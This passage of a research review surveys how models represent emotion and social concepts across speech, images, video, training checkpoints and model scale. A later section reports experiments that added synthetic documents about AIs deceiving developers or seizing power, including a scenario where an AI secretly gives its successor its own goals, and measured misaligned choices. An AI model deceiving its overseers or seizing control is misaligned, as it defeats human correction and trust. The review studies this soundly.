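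Li and colleagues also report that wav2vec 2.0 appears to discard non-verbal information that is less useful for recognising words. Dutta (2026), in *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language*, similarly argues that self-supervised training on speech often under-represents emotional cues. One possible reason is that wav2vec 2.0 has to pick the code for a hidden sound from a set that includes codes from elsewhere in the same recording. If the speaker is angry throughout, the anger affects all the options and does little to identify the right one. In next-token prediction, by contrast, tracking a mood that lasts for a whole document can improve hundreds of predictions. If this explanation is right, two objectives can reward tracking a mood to very different degrees even though both use unlabelled data. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) points out that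 nobody has yet established how speech models process emotion internally.

### Pictures with and without captions

Image models can be trained without any words. SimCLR, a common form of contrastive training, makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and treats them as a matching pair.

Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, tested 180 image models on how well they predicted people's responses to pictures. Their main collection had 900 photographs that people had rated for arousal, valence and beauty. For each layer of each model, the researchers fitted a linear regression from the activations to the average ratings. They then calculated

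share of explainable variance = *r*² / *r*²(split),

where *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and *r*(split) is the correlation between the average ratings of two halves of the raters, adjusted for the smaller groups. Dividing by the second term allows for disagreement among people, which no model could predict.

On average, 22 self-supervised models predicted the ratings as well (correlation 0.688) as models trained with category labels on the same collection of images (0.685). The best self-supervised model explained 69% of the explainable variance. Networks with random weights always did worse than the trained versions, so the information came from training and not just from the networks' design.

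This is good evidence that a model can learn something related to valence and arousal without text. But the ratings describe how a picture makes its viewer feel, which can differ from what anyone in the picture feels. For example, a photograph of someone laughing at an injured animal is unpleasant to look at, even though the person in it is amused. A network could also predict many of the ratings by distinguishing subjects that viewers respond to differently, such as spiders and sunsets. Pictures of people were the hardest category in the main collection, with an average correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for landscapes.

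The choice of training pictures mattered too. Conwell and colleagues examined 24 networks of the same design, each trained on indoor scenes for a different task. The best had learned to classify objects or scenes, but even those did much worse than a network of the same design trained on more varied pictures.

Models that also learn from captions do better still. OpenAI's CLIP learned contrastively from 400 million pictures paired with text. Its best version explained 87% of the explainable variance, compared with 73% for the best model trained without captions. In 2021, OpenAI researchers found individual neurons in CLIP that responded to an emotion in several forms. A "happiness" neuron responded both to smiles and to words such as "joy".

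CLIP's emotion neurons don't show that pictures alone produce emotion concepts, because the captions it trained on often name feelings. A caption such as "a picture of a beautiful sunset" gives CLIP something close to a label. CLIP also trained on several hundred times as many pictures as most of the models in the comparison.

A family of models called SLIP removes some of these differences. Its developers trained networks of three sizes on the same 15 million pictures, using SimCLR's method, CLIP's method or both. CLIP's method, which uses captions, beat SimCLR's, which uses only pictures, by 0.04 of the explainable variance in the small network and 0.05 in the large one, with no reliable difference in the medium one. Combining the two methods did best at every size, though OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on a larger collection, did better still. Captions therefore seem to help, but much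 of CLIP's advantage probably comes from the quantity and variety of its pictures. This comparison can't separate the general benefit of language from the benefit of captions that mention feelings, and Conwell and colleagues call for experiments that control for words about feelings.

*Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues, 2024) used the same SLIP models to predict how beautiful people rated photographs. Averaged over the three model sizes, training with captions alone had no significant advantage over training with pictures alone, but adding captions to SimCLR's method improved prediction by 0.067. The researchers also had other models caption the photographs, then tried to predict the ratings from the captions. The best combination of captioning system and language model explained 60% of the explainable variance,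 compared with 83% for CLIP's image network. These captions left out much of what made a picture beautiful to people, though better captions might narrow the gap.

### Watching people interact

Still photographs contain limited evidence about what people are doing together. In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) used 250 three-second videos of everyday social actions. People had rated the videos for features such as whether those shown were communicating or acting jointly, and the researchers tried to predict these ratings from more than 350 models. They gave image and video models the clips, and language models one-sentence captions written by people.

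The table shows correlations with human ratings on 50 clips the researchers had set aside. It compares a leading text model with DeiT-3 and CLIP, the only two image models among the 30 best overall. DeiT-3 learned from pictures with category labels.

| Rating | DeiT-3 (pictures and labels) | CLIP (pictures and captions) | all-mpnet-base-v2 (given human captions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing each other | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
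| Communicating | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Acting jointly | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Valence | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Arousal | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Across all the models, language models predicted joint action and arousal better than image and video models did. For valence, they beat image models but not video models. The comparison is uneven, so it doesn't show that a network needs language to learn about social interaction. The image models had to work from pixels, whereas the language models received descriptions from people who had already watched the clips and decided what mattered. The instructions for writing these descriptions asked for the "actions and interactions" of the people shown.

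The captions' success also depended little on sentence structure. Shuffling the words left most predictions about as good as before, but removing nouns or verbs usually made them worse. Much of the information was therefore in the choice of words, as with static word vectors and emotion stories.

Garcia and colleagues found no notable difference between the image models trained with captions and those trained without, or between the self-supervised and label-trained ones. This is evidence against a large benefit from language during training. But the models differed in many other ways, and the researchers say they can't isolate the effect of any single factor.

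#### Which interactions are alike?

In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) used the same clips for a different test. They showed 245 people three clips at a time and asked which was the odd one out, collecting 49,484 judgments. Two clips counted as similar if people often chose the third clip as the odd one out. Garcia and Isik then checked whether a model's activations placed the same clips close together, without first fitting a regression to the human data.

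| Model | Trained on | Match with human similarity (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual MPNet, given captions | Text, to compare sentences | 0.134 |
| CLIP | Pictures and captions | 0.127 |
| X3D-M | Video with action labels | 0.124 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Unlabelled video | 0.087 |
| VideoMAE | Unlabelled video | 0.087 |
| DINO | Unlabelled pictures | 0.075 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, small version | Unlabelled video | 0.058 |
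| RoBERTa-base, given captions | Text, to fill in hidden words | 0.026 |

The highest possible score was about 0.213 because people did not fully agree with one another. The self-supervised video models scored poorly, even V-JEPA 2, which had learned from roughly a million hours of video by predicting missing parts. The top three models' scores are too close to rank them with confidence from 50 test clips.

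RoBERTa-base did worse than every image and video model, even though it learned from text and was given human captions, so language alone can't explain MPNet's lead. MPNet had further training to place sentences with similar meanings close together, which suits this test. In the earlier study, a regression on RoBERTa's activations predicted valence with a correlation of 0.68, so they contained relevant information, but they weren't arranged mainly by the features people used to compare the clips. The same may be true of the video models.

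Garcia and Isik's next experiment supports that possibility. They fine-tuned the video models on human judgments of 200 clips, changing less than 2% of the parameters, and tested them on the other 50. The match rose from 0.058 to 0.165 for V-JEPA 2.1 and from 0.087 to 0.172 for V-JEPA 2. Training V-JEPA 2.1 to imitate MPNet's similarities instead raised the match to only 0.123, so the model learned something from the human judgments that the captions did not provide.

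They also tested V-JEPA 2.1 on animations of two geometric shapes that help each other or get in each other's way. The animations have no faces or speech, so they test whether a model can recognise a social relationship from movement. Before fine-tuning, a probe on V-JEPA 2.1 classified the interactions as friendly, neutral or adversarial with 55% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. After fine-tuning on the clips of real people, a new probe reached 81%, close to the 83% agreement among humans.

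Garcia and Isik conclude that social perception is latent in video models and that the right training signal makes it accessible. The improvement on such different material is impressive, but the fine-tuning used thousands of human judgments about social scenes, so it may have created part of the ability instead of just exposing it. Applying the same fine-tuning to a network with random weights would help show how much of the ability came from the original video training.

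### Where language may be necessary

None of the social or affective concepts in these studies clearly required language. The gap between captions and pictures was widest for arousal, followed by joint action, but the gap for arousal probably comes more from how the clips were presented than from the concept itself. In the video study, the image models received seven still frames from each clip and their activations were averaged, which hides the speed of a movement, while a caption could mention that people were fighting. Speech models detect arousal easily from sound, where loudness and pitch are obvious clues. Whether a model needs language for a concept therefore depends on what other evidence its data contain.

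Beliefs, motives and care are harder to infer, because the same visible behaviour can fit several states of mind. A silent film can show Sally leaving before Anne moves the marble, and a model could better predict where Sally will look for it by tracking her belief, but these image and video studies did not test false beliefs. The animated shapes come closest to a test of intention, but a probe could classify them partly from simple patterns of approach and avoidance, even if the model did not represent either shape's goal.

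A better experiment would train the same network on the same videos three times: without captions, with captions that describe only visible actions, and with captions that also mention feelings and motives. Researchers could then compare the models on new scenes in which similar movements have different intentions. The SLIP models come closest to this design, but they learned from still pictures, and nobody removed the emotional words from their captions.

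## Training histories: which concepts appear, when, and at what scale

A developer who knows what text a model will train on might want to predict whether the model will represent a concept such as fear, when in training the representation will appear, and what form it will take. Fear might have its own direction, for example, or share one with anger. Researchers have theories that bear on all three questions, but they have mostly tested them on grammar, facts and synthetic data.

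### A table of contexts and next words

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) offers a theory of the order in which a model learns concepts. The theory represents the training text as a table with a row for every word in the vocabulary and a column for every context. A cell contains 1 if the word ever follows that context and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average from its entries gives a centred table, *S̃*. In a simplified version of training, the scores a model gives to words end up with nearly the same pattern as *S̃*, although the model never builds the table.

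Singular value decomposition splits any table into a sum of simpler ones:

*S̃* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each term, or factor, has a list of weights for the words (*u*), a list of weights for the contexts (*v*), and a singular value (σ) that measures how much of the table the factor accounts for.

The following table is an illustration with invented contexts.

| Next word | "The good news came and she" | "The bad news came and she" | "He insulted her, so she" | "Something growled and she" |
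|---|---|---|---|---|
| smiled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| laughed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| shouted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| trembled | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After centring, this table has two factors. The first gives "smiled" and "laughed" a weight of +½ and "shouted" and "trembled" a weight of −½, so it separates positive from negative. Its singular value is √2.5, or about 1.58. The second gives the positive words a weight of zero and "shouted" and "trembled" opposite weights, so it separates anger from fear. Its singular value is 1.

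Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that, under certain conditions, a factor stays close to zero early in training and then rises sharply, at a time proportional to 1/σ. If the model in this example learned to separate positive from negative after 1,000 steps, it would learn to separate anger from fear after about 1,580.

The model learns the broader distinction first here only because of how many contexts of each kind the text contains. Suppose the text had *n* different contexts like the insult and *n* like the growl. The squared singular values would then be 2 + *n*/2 for the distinction between positive and negative, and *n* for the distinction between anger and fear. These are equal when *n* is 4, and with more such contexts the model would learn the finer distinction first. The theory therefore doesn't imply that models always learn coarse emotions before fine ones.

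In an experiment on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", a small transformer did learn the broad distinction first, telling animals from plants after 20 passes through the data and learning finer categories, such as living in water, between passes 40 and 200. In samples of children's stories and Wikipedia text, the factors mostly reflected grammar and word type, including past-tense verbs, months and numbers. Single factors seldom matched a human category, and the researchers had to combine five to seven to find one. So even if the theory's predicted order is correct, the first factor in real text may not be valence.

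The theory also greatly simplifies training. It assumes that vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, which is untrue of most language models. It optimizes each context's vector separately, without a network that computes the vector from the words. In a real corpus, almost every long context occurs only once, so its column would contain a single 1, and the table would show little beyond how common each word is. A real network can learn more than this because it processes similar contexts in similar ways.

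The proof about timing also has a gap because it uses squared error as the loss instead of cross-entropy. Two papers from 2026 partly close this gap for very simple networks. *How Cross-Entropy Learns Data Modes* finds a similar sequence under cross-entropy if the starting weights line up with the factors in the data. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* gives the first analysis of how such a network changes at each point in training under cross-entropy, and identifies effects that do not occur with squared error. Under cross-entropy, the network's scores can also overshoot their final arrangement, so a half-trained model may not be just a rougher version of the finished one.

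### What a limited network keeps

*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, examines which regularities in text a network of limited size makes easy for a linear probe to read. The paper studies a network that must compress a fixed set of context features into a small number of dimensions. Training with cross-entropy favours directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction.

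In the simplest case, a feature's priority is how often it matters multiplied by how much it improves prediction when it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clue to the writer's anger matters in 10% of passages and lowers the loss by 0.07 bits per prediction there, while a clue about nested brackets matters in 0.5% of passages and lowers it by 1 bit. Their priorities are 0.007 and 0.005, so a network with room for only one would keep the clue about anger.

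This product law holds only when the features are orthogonal, meaning roughly that they vary independently. Suppose that, in a linear model, the writer's anger affects the next word, and swearing adds no predictive information once anger is accounted for. The product law gives swearing a score of zero. But if anger and swearing have a correlation of 0.8, a network that kept only the direction for swearing would still get 0.8², or 64%, of the benefit of tracking anger. The value of keeping one feature depends on which others the network keeps, so scoring each feature separately can't determine which ones are worth keeping.

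The general result therefore concerns a whole subspace, which is a set of dimensions taken together. The theory first "whitens" the features, re-expressing them as uncorrelated combinations with equal variance. It then identifies the subspace that the network should preserve, which is the same however a researcher names or divides the original features. This limits what the law can predict about social concepts. If care and politeness usually occur together in text, the theory may predict that a model will preserve a subspace containing both, without predicting a separate direction for care.

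The directions the theory favours were the easiest to read in synthetic tasks, in transformers trained for the study and in pretrained language models. In the controlled settings, they were also the most effective and selective for steering. These experiments test a general law and don't establish where fear or care would rank in a real corpus.

### How often a fact has to appear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured commonness directly by counting how often pairs of terms occur together in real training data. They studied factual relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. For each relation, they used eight examples to fit a linear formula,

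*o* ≈ **W***s* + *b*,

where *s* is the model's activations for the subject, such as "France", and *o* is its activations just before it gives the answer. They then used the formula to edit the subject's activations and counted how often the model switched to the intended new answer. This success rate, which they call causality, is a test of use.

Across relations and checkpoints, the success rate correlated more strongly with how often subjects and answers appeared together (0.82) than with the overall frequency of subjects (0.66) or answers (0.59). The average success rate rose above 90% once pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to be sure.

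The OLMo checkpoints ranged from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. Whether a checkpoint represented a relation depended on how many times the relation's pairs had appeared together, not on how far training had progressed. We can therefore predict when a model will represent a relation, as well as whether it will. If pairs in a relation appeared together ten times per billion tokens, OLMo-7B should reach the threshold after about 100 billion tokens.

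The threshold applies to this linear form, not to knowledge in general. Given a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but the linear edits worked only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. The model could evidently retrieve many of these facts in some other way.

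Merullo and colleagues observed these frequencies but did not change them, so common relations may also be easier to represent for some other reason. They left out non-factual relations, partly because these are harder to count. Emotion would be especially hard to count, because a search can find "France" near "Paris" but would miss a story that conveys grief without naming it. We can't assume the figure of 1,000 applies to fear, in part because the linear formula maps many subjects to many answers, while an emotion direction measures how strongly one concept is present.

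### Dating a concept

Researchers can use checkpoints to see when a model acquires an ability. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) did this for subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the keys". Their crosscoder, a type of sparse autoencoder, learns one dictionary of features for several checkpoints at once, so researchers can follow the same feature through training. They estimated how much removing each feature would hurt the model's choice of verb at each checkpoint.

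In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from chance (about 50%) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. At 1 billion tokens, the model relied on features for word fragments such as "-ists". By 4 billion, a feature for plural nouns that refer to people had become important. Of this feature's total effect across three checkpoints, 2% was at 1 billion tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion. In OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations continued to change until training ended at 3 trillion, so a concept can change form long after the model's answers have stopped improving.

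When a concept seems to appear in training also depends on how researchers measure it. A model's final matrix, the readout, converts activations into scores for words, and it too changes during training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". The checkpoint's own readout scored "is" above "are", but when they applied the finished model's readout to the same activations, "are" scored higher.

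The readout of the Pythia models reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training (roughly 1.2 to 3.3 billion tokens). Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement was rising steeply during this period. Part of that rise may therefore reflect the model learning to express information about grammatical number that its activations already contained. In small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned, a faster readout made the right answers appear sooner relative to when the information appeared in the activations, with little effect on the final loss. He et al. trained each of these small models only once.

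A concept may begin to affect what a model does at a different point in training from when a probe can first read it or when the model can first express it, as the gap Xun found between probing and steering in Pythia suggests. Anyone forecasting when fear appears would have to specify which of these three they mean.

#### False beliefs arrive late

Belief is the social concept whose development during training is best documented. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested seven models on 192 short passages. In one, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to "garage" and "fridge" after "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". In matching passages, David watches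 Marta move the wine.

The Pythia models, which had up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on 299 billion tokens, stayed at chance overall. So did OLMo 2 1B, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. Only OLMo 2 7B and 13B improved, late in the first stage of pretraining. That stage ran to 3.9 trillion tokens for the 7B model and 5 trillion for the 13B. Size and data both seem to matter, although the two families also differ in other ways.

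That is about a thousand times as much text as Pythia-1B needed for agreement. The readout probably doesn't explain the delay, because He and colleagues found that the readout reorganised within the first few per cent of training in OLMo-2-7B too.

What the models had learned was fragile. The next table gives OLMo 2 13B's accuracy averaged over its checkpoints, so it describes the whole training run, not the finished model.

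| Final sentence | David missed the move | David saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| "David thinks the wine is in the" | 67.5% | 50.3% |
| "David goes to get the wine from the" | 29.5% | 78.1% |

The word "thinks" made the model more likely to predict the old location, whether or not David knew about the move. This could be a word association, since people often write "thinks" when the belief may be wrong. Without "thinks", the model was only slightly above chance on false beliefs, even at the last checkpoint of the first training stage.

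OLMo 2 13B generally learned to report where an object was before it learned to predict where someone would look for it, as one would expect if tracking beliefs depends on tracking events. But it remained poor at identifying who had put the object in its first location, which it should need to know to work out who believes what. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities instead of a single ability.

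*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) also tracked false-belief performance over the training of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Across all available checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, performance varied considerably from one checkpoint to the next, though the general trend matched that in a sample of 50. Estimates of exactly when in training the ability appears could therefore be misleading if they rely on only a few checkpoints.

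### Model size and the form of emotion

For emotion, researchers have mostly compared finished models of different sizes. The most direct test of a forecast is *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026). Hollowell registered predictions before collecting the data, then extracted representations of Anthropic's 171 emotions from Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

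All six models had a main axis that followed valence and a second that followed arousal less closely. The table shows the base models.

| Base model | Variation on first component | First component and valence (*r*) | Second component and arousal (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 31.6% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 9B | 29.8% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 27B | 26.7% | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Valence hardly changed with model size. The first component accounted for less of the variation in larger models, by 4.9 percentage points in the base models and 4.6 in the tuned ones, although Hollowell had predicted it would account for more. Larger models spread the differences between emotions over more dimensions but did not separate the emotions any better. A simple classifier identified the emotion of a story about equally well at every size.

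The arousal correlation rose as predicted, but the rise was not significant in the registered test (*p* = 0.24). That test was too conservative because it treated the correlations as independent, though all used the same 45 rated emotions. A test that accounted for this gave strong evidence of a rise, but Hollowell had not registered that test. The choice of layer is a bigger problem, because reading the 2B base model one layer later raised its correlation from 0.50 to 0.66, leaving almost no difference from the 27B model.

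Van der Ben and colleagues found that representations in Gemma-4-E4B stayed similar from layer to layer even when the first component stopped following valence. The first component at a single layer can therefore be a poor guide to what a model represents.

Hollowell also tested whether the arrangement of emotions in one model predicts the arrangement in another. The test fitted a rotation and a single change of scale to four-fifths of the emotions, then used them to predict the rest. Every emotion predicted from the 2B base model landed closest to the correct emotion in the 27B base model. This result may depend heavily on vocabulary, since the same method worked on the models' input vectors alone. When the two models were tested with different story topics, simple word counts matched about 88% of the emotions, doing as well as the fitted maps.

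Google trained the two smaller models partly to imitate the predictions of a larger model, a method called distillation, but trained the 27B model from scratch. These training methods may account for differences between the sizes and for some of the similarities.

Other studies do find that larger models separate emotions better. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) reports that probes for sentiment and emotion improved with size across Llama-3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Zhang and Zhong found the same pattern in other models. Hollowell's stories were written to instructions that each convey one particular emotion, which may have made them easy enough for even the smallest model.

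Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, looked for hierarchies in which specific emotions, such as optimism, belong to broader ones, such as joy. They gave each model 5,000 sentences written by GPT-4o, each followed by "The emotion in this sentence is", and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to 135 emotion words. They counted optimism as a kind of joy if "joy" was usually likely when "optimism" was, but "optimism" was less often likely when "joy" was.

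GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced no meaningful hierarchy of emotions, while Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters produced progressively deeper ones. The 405B model's hierarchy was the deepest, but the 70B model's was closest to the way people group emotions. The correlation with a standard human emotion wheel was 0.38 for the 8B model, 0.64 for the 70B model and 0.51 for the 405B model.

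These hierarchies come from the words the models choose, so the extra levels in larger models may only reflect a wider emotional vocabulary. When Okawa and colleagues grouped the models' internal representations instead, larger models again produced more levels, but the groups did not match established psychological categories. The researchers compare the trend to children learning finer emotional distinctions as they grow up, but the trend is across models of different sizes, not stages of training. Testing whether a model learns to tell positive from negative emotions before it can tell anger from fear would require checkpoints from a single training run.

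### Forecasts and tests

| Forecast | Tests on social concepts | Tests on grammar, facts or synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| A representation will appear | Emotion directions found in one Gemma 2 model also appeared in its relatives | Linear fact relations appeared above a frequency threshold, and common, useful directions became easy to read |
| When it will appear | Researchers recorded when false-belief performance improved, but did not predict the date from the corpus | Small networks learned factors in roughly the predicted order, and researchers recorded when agreement improved |
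| What form it will take | Valence stayed steady with size, the prediction about the first component failed, and the one about arousal remains unsettled | Theory predicted which directions would be easiest to read, and which would steer best in controlled settings |

The successful forecasts about emotion extend a pattern from one model to similar ones. None predicts from a corpus which emotions a model will represent. Such a prediction would require estimating how often the text expresses each emotion, how much the emotion helps to predict later words, and which other features usually accompany it.

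## Corpus experiments: changing the text a model learns from

Merullo and colleagues observed how often facts appeared in the training text but did not vary that frequency. Researchers can test a cause directly by changing the text and training the model again. Few have done so, because each version of the text needs its own training run. Most of those few have measured only how the model behaves afterwards.

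### Adding toxic text

Developers often remove insults and hate speech from training text so that models won't produce them. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this filtering also makes toxic output harder to suppress later.

Their argument starts from the fact that a network usually represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. They define the entanglement of feature *i* as

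entanglement of *i* = the largest |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. Suppose the direction closest to toxicity is the one for slang, and their cosine is 0.8. Moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also moves them 8 units away from slang. The less entangled a concept is, the fewer side effects steering should have.

To find out how entanglement depends on data, the researchers trained tiny transformers on sequences from three generators that produced the same four symbols by different rules. The network had four dimensions for 12 features, so at least one pair of directions had to have an absolute cosine of about 0.43 or more. In practice, the well-represented features had an average entanglement of about 0.8. When one generator supplied little of the data, its features were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement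 fell towards the average as its share rose.

The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B on the same clean web text, about 20 billion tokens. They added posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%, and trained each version twice.

Toxicity became somewhat easier to detect in the activations. The researchers trained a linear probe on each attention head to distinguish toxic statements from harmless ones. Average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point between the 0% and 25% versions, but more heads reached high accuracy. Those heads matter most for steering, because the method shifts activations only in the 30 selected heads.

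The next table compares the clean version with the 10% version on prompts about minority groups. An automated tool scored the models' output for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. The loss is measured on ordinary web text, so a rise means the treatment has damaged the model's general ability to predict.

| Treatment | Clean text: toxicity | Clean text: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
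|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and its loss was much lower. The 4chan model's advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, designed to provoke toxic replies. There, medium steering gave it a toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, about the same trade-off as strong steering of the clean model (13.3 at 2.88).

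Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made steered output more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean model's. Results were similar after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. Toxicity on the first set of prompts fell from 38.9 with no 4chan text to 26.9 with 15%, then rose to 29.3 with 20%. Fine-tuning on example replies lowered toxicity far less, and adding 4chan text changed that result by at most two points.

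Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to lower entanglement, but they measured entanglement only in the tiny transformers. In the Olmo models, they measured probe accuracy and the effects of steering. Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model and by 0.28 in the clean one. If steering had shifted both models equally, lower entanglement should have meant a smaller rise in the 4chan model. But the same setting may well have shifted the 4chan model further, since its toxicity also fell further. The experiment shows that training on toxic text can make toxicity easier to suppress, but whether lower entanglement is the reason still needs a direct test.

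### Text about how AI behaves

A language model's training text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about AI systems that deceive their developers. A model playing an AI assistant might therefore predict that the assistant will behave the same way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of such text. Each model received 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining, a later stage with longer, higher-quality documents.

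For one model, the researchers used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI and hostile fictional machines. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. For other models, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles and lecture transcripts, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

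The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned option, which respects the developers' and users' aims, and a misaligned one, such as deceiving them or seizing power. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly substitute its own. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the scenarios in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles. They wrote none for the 1,503 drawn from textbooks, so they could use those questions to test whether the effect extends to new scenarios.

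The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices for every version. "Late" documents appeared only in midtraining, and "last" documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end. After post-training, the models also received an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Base: articles | Base: textbooks | Post-trained: articles | Post-trained: textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
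| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Unfiltered + bad conduct throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Unfiltered + bad conduct, late | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Unfiltered + bad conduct, last | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered + good conduct throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Unfiltered + good conduct, late | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
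| Unfiltered + good conduct, last | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Filtered + good conduct throughout | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| Filtered + good conduct, late | 2.3 | 0.8 | 12.6 | 9.8 |
| Filtered + good conduct, last | 2.8 | 1.5 | 12.4 | 10.6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, both before and after post-training, and on both sets of questions. The effect of filtering is harder to interpret because the unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to pick an answer based on its position. The researchers averaged over both orders of the options, so this tendency pulls the model's score towards 50%, the misalignment rate for random choices. Part of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models may therefore reflect how they handle multiple-choice questions. The researchers also trained each version only once.

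The effect of documents about bad conduct depended on when they appeared in training. When they appeared throughout, the finished assistant made fewer misaligned choices than one trained on unfiltered text (20.9% against 33.5%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made misconduct easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues found for toxicity. But when such documents appeared only late, the finished assistant did worse than the one trained on unfiltered text.

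The study measured behaviour and did not look for concepts inside the models. A model could choose the honest option because its training text contained more honest AI characters, without representing honesty any differently. Tice and colleagues released the models so that others could probe them. Until someone does, we can't say whether filtering weakened the models' concept of deception or only their expectation that an AI would deceive.

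Some evidence suggests that the models learned something fairly narrow. The researchers also rewrote public-domain fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to give the characters a kind and loyal AI companion, but this worked far less well than the documents based on test scenarios. They suggest the main reason may be that those documents resembled the questions.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good conduct, another on 230,000 about bad conduct, and a third on neither. They then trained all three further in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

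On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In realistic conversations, both copies that had received extra documents did at least as well as the third. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the copy trained on bad conduct did best. On tasks where the copies acted as agents, their averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the topic of misconduct more prominent, which could help later training discourage misconduct.

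These results would have been hard to predict by reading the documents. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of prediction, with over 5,000 questions about how fine-tuning on 32 datasets affects 17 models. Chen proposes a method in which a language model rates how strongly a dataset encourages misbehaviour. A simple formula then combines that rating with how common each failure is and how prone the model already was to it. Chen finds the method promising but not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of training data. So far it has been applied only to fine-tuning, not pretraining.

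### Adding reflections and compassion

Researchers can add text that expresses the values they want a model to have, instead of text that describes how AI systems behave. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the documents in a training corpus. Another model wrote each reflection, commenting on the preceding text according to a list of principles. Half the annotated text was harmful and half harmless, so that the model being trained would not associate the reflections only with harmful material.

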